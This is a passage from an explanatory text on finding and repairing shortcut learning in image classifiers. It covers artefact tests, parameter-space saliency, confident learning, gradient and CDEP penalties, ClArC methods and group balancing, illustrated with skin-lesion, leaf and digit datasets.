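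The developer then trains a new network on the right-hand strips alone. Its test accuracy is 80%, compared with a majority-class rate of 50%, so the strip predicts the label and is not just a suppressor. Within each greenhouse, the accuracy and the majority-class rate are both 80%, so the strip identifies the greenhouse but adds no information about the leaf.

Finally, the developer tests the original network on 500 diseased and 500 healthy leaves from greenhouse C, whose camera leaves no strip. Accuracy is 81%. If the missing strip were the only difference, accuracy should be about 83.5%, the average of the 70% and 97% for the two classes from greenhouse B. The 2.5-point shortfall may come from different lighting or tomato varieties. With this test alone, the developer would have seen the drop from 91.4% but not known how much of it came from the strip.

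### Tracing a mistake to parts of the network

These tests describe a whole dataset, but a developer may also need to know why a network got one particular picture wrong. Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, look for the filters most responsible. Their method, parameter-space saliency, measures how sensitive the loss $L$ is to each parameter $\theta_i$ for a picture $x$ with label $y$. It then averages the size of that sensitivity over the set of parameters $\alpha_k$ that make up filter $k$:

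$$s_k = \frac{1}{|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i \in \alpha_k}\left|\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|, \qquad \hat{s}_k = \frac{s_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s_k$ over a validation set. If a filter has a value of 0.08 for this picture, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, its final score is 6. Without this adjustment, the early filters would dominate the results, because the loss is more sensitive to them for almost every picture.

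Levin and colleagues tested the scores on ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Switching off the 100 highest-scoring filters lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. Switching off about 30 filters corrected the most pictures, 12%. The scores therefore identify filters that contribute to a mistake, but removing those filters usually doesn't correct it. Adjusting the filters worked better. A single training step on one misclassified picture, limited to 150 filters (about 0.6% of the total), corrected that picture as often as a step that changed the whole network. It also corrected more of the other pictures with similar filter scores than adjusting random filters did.

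The method finds the pixels involved by multiplying the scores of the chosen filters by 100 and calculating which pixels would move the picture's actual scores toward the exaggerated ones. In a picture of a great white shark that ResNet-50 had misclassified as a killer whale, the map highlighted a seal and a boat. Covering the seal did not correct the answer, but covering all the most strongly highlighted areas did. When the researchers pasted the highlighted region onto 40 other shark pictures, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by an average of 3.75%. The region affects the prediction, but an increase that small would rarely change the answer by itself. Killer whales in ImageNet often appear near similar man-made structures, which may explain the association.

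The method treats the recorded label as correct. If the label is wrong, the highest-scoring filters may have produced the right answer. Levin and colleagues show an example where the network's answer fits the picture better than the recorded label does, so it makes sense to check the label before concluding that the filters are at fault.

### Finding wrong labels

Confident learning is a common way to find labels worth checking. Networks first predict the class of each picture without having trained on it, because a network that had memorised a wrong label would agree with it. The method then calculates a threshold for each class $j$, equal to the average probability of that class among the pictures labelled $j$:

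$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} p_j(x)$$

The method flags a picture as a possible label error if its predicted probability for class $j$ is at least $t_j$ but it has a different label. Using a separate threshold for each class compensates for networks that tend to assign higher probabilities to some classes than to others.

An artefact can make the labelling errors that strengthened it harder to find. In the earlier example of pictures exported in folders, where 10% of the labels were wrong, the trace in the corner influences the prediction more than the object does. For a typical mislabelled picture, an ideal network would therefore give the wrong label a probability of about 70%, so confident learning would not flag it. The method would find only about 5% of the wrong labels. If the developer covered the corner before training the networks, confident learning would find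 99% of them, and about 92% of the pictures it flagged would be mislabelled. It is therefore better to look for artefacts before searching for wrong labels.

Influence scores estimate how much each training picture affects the network. The memorisation score from Feldman and Zhang is one example, but it requires training many networks. A cheaper approximation compares two pictures' gradients at several points $t$ during training:

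$$I(i, j) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(x_j, y_j)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of the training steps. A positive score means that training on picture $i$ tends to reduce the loss on picture $j$. A high score of a picture with itself means that it pulls the parameters strongly in its own direction, as a mislabelled picture often does. These are the same gradients that parameter-space saliency uses, but the scores need them from during training because they are close to zero once the network fits the picture.

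High self-influence is a reason to look at a picture, not to delete it, because rare but correctly labelled pictures can score highly too.

Finding pictures that contain an artefact is a separate problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering method, to label pictures automatically by whether they contained a misleading feature. SpRAy struggled with complex features, and also when very few pictures broke the usual association between the feature and the class, which are the pictures many repair methods need most.

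### Changing the data

Correcting labels takes expert time but can weaken a shortcut considerably. In the folder example, the true accuracy of an ideal network would rise from 86% to 99%, because the object would again outweigh the corner. Corrected labels do not help when the artefact follows the true class, as the black strip does in the leaf dataset.

Another option is to reprocess all the pictures from the original files, with the same cropping, resizing and compression for every class. This removes differences that the dataset's compilers introduced, but not those from the cameras. Identical processing can even enlarge a difference, as it did for the padding around the aeroplane pictures. Repeating the test on the region alone would show whether it still helps distinguish the classes.

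Cropping is simple when the region is always in the same place. If the developer of the invented leaf classifier crops the right-hand 10% of every picture and retrains the network, accuracy might fall from 91.4% to 88% on the original test set but rise from 81% to 87% on greenhouse C. Comparing only the original test accuracies would lead the developer to reject this repair. Averaging accuracy equally across the four groups in the table would avoid that mistake, because the original network's average is only about 82%.

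Replacing the background can also remove useful information. When Bissoto and colleagues gave every skin image the same averaged background, the AUC fell on both the original collection and the outside one. If the background had contained only artefacts peculiar to the original collection, the outside AUC should not have dropped. Either the two collections share some artefacts, the surrounding skin helps with the diagnosis, or the replacement damaged the images.

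Leaving out the affected images does little harm to performance if plenty remain. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) studied 21,654 skin images with coloured patches beside about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. On patch-free test images, a network trained without the patch images reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for one trained on everything. Removing the affected images would have done much more harm if the patches had been in the malignant images, which made up only about a tenth of the collection.

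### Penalising attribution outside the object

A developer can also keep the pictures unchanged and discourage the network from using certain pixels. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty on the gradient to the usual loss:

$$L = -\sum_n \log p_{y_n}(x_n) + \lambda \sum_n \sum_i \left(A_{ni}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}} \sum_k \log p_k(x_n)\right)^2$$

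The mask $A_{ni}$ is 1 if pixel $i$ of picture $n$ should not matter and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves out a small standard penalty on the network's weights. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes sensitivity to the masked pixels more strongly.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in a randomly chosen corner. The square's brightness encoded the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images and 55% of the test images correctly. With the penalty, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as the network's accuracy on ordinary digits. The main extra work is drawing the masks, although not every picture needs one. In a smaller experiment with coloured images, masks for 50 pictures (0.2% of the dataset) were enough to change the network's rule consistently, as long as every training batch included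 masked examples.

Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult when the validation set has the same fault, because the network that relies most on the shortcut may have the highest validation accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda$ until the two parts of the loss are about equal. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger value the network stopped learning the labels and did no better than guessing.

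They also suggest a version for developers who don't know where the fault is. After training one network, it masks the pixels with the largest gradients and trains a second network that has to use other pixels. On the digits, one round was enough to recover normal accuracy. Someone still has to judge which network is better, because if the first one already relied on the object, the procedure could steer the second away from it. In some cases, networks from later rounds went back to using the grey squares.

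A clean gradient map does not prove that the penalty worked. Suppose that a corner pixel has a value of 0 in pictures with a dark corner and 0.8 in the others, and the network adds the following amount to the melanoma score:

$$h(x) = 3 - 15\max(0,\, x-0.3) + 15\max(0,\, x-0.5)$$

This function equals 3 for every value up to 0.3 and 0 for every value from 0.5 up. Its slope is zero at both 0 and 0.8, so the corner has no gradient in any training picture and the penalty is zero. Replacing a dark corner with a light one still lowers the score by 3. Region exchange would reveal this, but another gradient map would not. A penalty based on integrated gradients with a black baseline also misses the influence of black pixels.

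Rieger and colleagues replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, which divides each class score into a part $\beta$ from a chosen group of pixels and a part $\gamma$ from everything else. Their method, CDEP, penalises $\beta$ for the pixels that should not matter. It needs only slightly more memory than ordinary training, whereas they estimate that gradient penalties more than double the requirement. They compared three penalties on digits with a grey patch in one corner and on digits whose colour indicated the class in training but was inverted in the test:

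| Training | Test accuracy, corner patch | Test accuracy, inverted colours |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Expected-gradients penalty | 97.8% | 10.0% |
| CDEP | 97.2% | 31.0% |

All three penalties worked for the patch, which occupied a separate area of the image. A digit's colour covers the same pixels as its shape, so masking an area cannot separate the two. The researchers instead penalised the contribution of individual pixels, because a single pixel has a colour but no shape. The gradient penalty did not reduce the network's reliance on colour, and expected gradients reached 10% accuracy only when the network gave the same answer for every image. CDEP raised accuracy to 31%, which is still far too low for a usable digit classifier.

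They then applied CDEP to the skin images with coloured patches. A program found the patches by looking for areas whose colour differed from light skin. This saved manual work, but the program would need adjusting for darker skin.

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Patch images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| All images, gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
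| All images, CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The gradient penalty made the network much worse, but memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate for it, and they could not try many settings. CDEP's advantage over leaving out the patch images was only 0.01. The more serious problem is that no malignant lesion in the collection had a patch beside it, so neither test set could show whether the network would miss a melanoma next to a patch. The patches had less weight in Grad-CAM maps after the repair, but pasting patches beside melanomas would have been a more direct test.

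### Removing an artefact from the internal representation

Some repairs change the numbers inside the network. Let $a$ be the list of activations that one layer produces for a picture. If adding an artefact always shifts $a$ in roughly the same direction, the developer can estimate that direction as a vector $v$ of length one and remove it:

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - \bar{a})$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation for pictures without the artefact. This method, P-ClArC, replaces the amount of the artefact in each picture with the average amount in clean pictures. It can often be applied without retraining, but it needs examples with and without the artefact. Both sets should come from the same class, or the direction may also capture differences between classes.

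Suppose the first number in $a$ measures a dark corner and the second measures the irregularity of a lesion. A picture has $a = (5, 2)$, and the clean average is $(1, 1)$. With the correct direction, $v = (1, 0)$, the result is $(1, 2)$, so only the corner signal changes. If the estimated direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the result is $(1.96, -0.28)$, which keeps some of the corner signal and loses the evidence from the lesion.

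*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) acknowledges that the method depends entirely on how well this direction describes the artefact. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, measured this for ResNet18 by adding artefacts to pictures and comparing the actual change in activations with the estimated direction. A cosine similarity of 1 would be a perfect match:

| Artefact and pictures used for the estimate | Weights of a linear classifier | Pattern-based direction |
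|---|---|---|
| Green box, matched pairs | 0.101 | 0.824 |
| Green box, ordinary dataset images | 0.042 | 0.563 |
| Reflection on skin, matched pairs | 0.343 | 0.617 |
| Reflection on skin, ordinary dataset images | 0.328 | 0.469 |

The pattern-based direction measures how each activation varies with the artefact's presence. A linear classifier's weights also cancel noise, a suppressor problem that Haufe and colleagues described for brain measurements. If the direction has cosine similarity $c$ with the artefact's shift, the method removes a fraction $c^2$ of the shift's squared length. This is 68% for a similarity of 0.824 and 22% for 0.469.

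Removing even an accurate direction may also remove useful information. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that uses striped hurdles to recognise horses. Removing the direction for hurdles can also weaken stripes, which the network needs to tell zebras from horses. Their version, R-ClArC, makes the correction only under certain conditions, such as when the network predicts a particular class or a separate detector finds the artefact. They report less damage to other predictions, while reliance on the artefact stayed low, on both artificial bird pictures and skin images. R-ClArC adds a step for each picture, and some versions rely on a detector that could itself be wrong.

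A related method, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to changes along $v$. The developer can limit this penalty to selected classes, but the method also needs an accurate direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested it with a timestamp and adhesive bandages on skin images and with an added colour artefact on X-rays of children's hands. It measured both accuracy on clean and biased images and how much the network still relied on the artefact. Using both kinds of measure is sensible because a network can score higher on one test set while still relying on the artefact.

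### "Not So Fast"

The skin-lesion study by Bissoto and colleagues gives a reason not to assume that a repair that works in a simple test will also work on medical images. They labelled seven artefacts by hand and used the labels to create a "trap set". In its training images, the artefacts were more strongly associated with the diagnosis than in the original data, and in its test images the associations were reversed. A network that relied on the artefacts would do well in training and validation but poorly on the test images.

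They then tried a method called Learning Not to Learn. Several small classifiers try to detect the seven artefacts from the main network's features, while training changes those features to make the artefacts harder to detect. At the same time, the features still have to support the diagnosis. These are the AUCs for ResNet18:

| Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscope images | Atlas, ordinary clinical photographs |
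|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Averaged background | 0.624 | 0.705 | Not reported |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

On the trap test, the unchanged network did worse than guessing and the repaired one barely better. But the repair raised the AUC on outside dermoscope images by 0.038. The gain on clinical photographs was similar to or smaller than the variation between runs. Averaging the background did best on the trap test but lowered the score on the outside dermoscope images, so the best repair depends on which of the two tests is used.

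A larger network trained with Learning Not to Learn reached 0.701 on the clinical photographs, compared with 0.634 for an unrepaired network. The repaired network was a ResNet152 but the unrepaired one was an Inception-v4, so the improvement may not come from the repair alone. More training images, deeper artefact classifiers and a different division of the network did not improve the results. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that current methods were not ready to solve the problem for skin lesions. One reason is that hair, gel bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion, where changing the background cannot remove them.

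### Balancing the groups

Other repairs try to break the association between the artefact and the label. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, using a set with equal numbers of pictures from every combination of class and artefact. It is fast, but the smallest group limits the size of the set. The invented leaf training set has 400 pictures in each of its two smaller groups, so the balanced set could contain 1,600. If the smallest group had 10 pictures, it could contain 40. Group DRO keeps all the pictures but gives more weight to groups with a high loss. However, a large network may memorise the few unusual pictures and continue to use the shortcut on new ones.

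Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation creates the missing combinations. An image generator alters each training picture until the network changes its answer, and an expert checks whether the true class has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label. This can work even if the artefact appeared in every picture of one class and none of the other, when neither balancing method can be used. It needs a good image generator and many expert judgements. In experiments, researchers can replace the expert with an unbiased network, but someone repairing a real fault would rarely have such a network.

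Delzer and Bender compared Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation with Group DRO, Deep Feature Reweighting, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC on small datasets with very strong misleading associations. The methods based on explanations generally did better than Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. Bender helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The study also found that choosing settings was unreliable, because the validation sets contained so few pictures that broke the association that a handful of them could decide which repair looked best.
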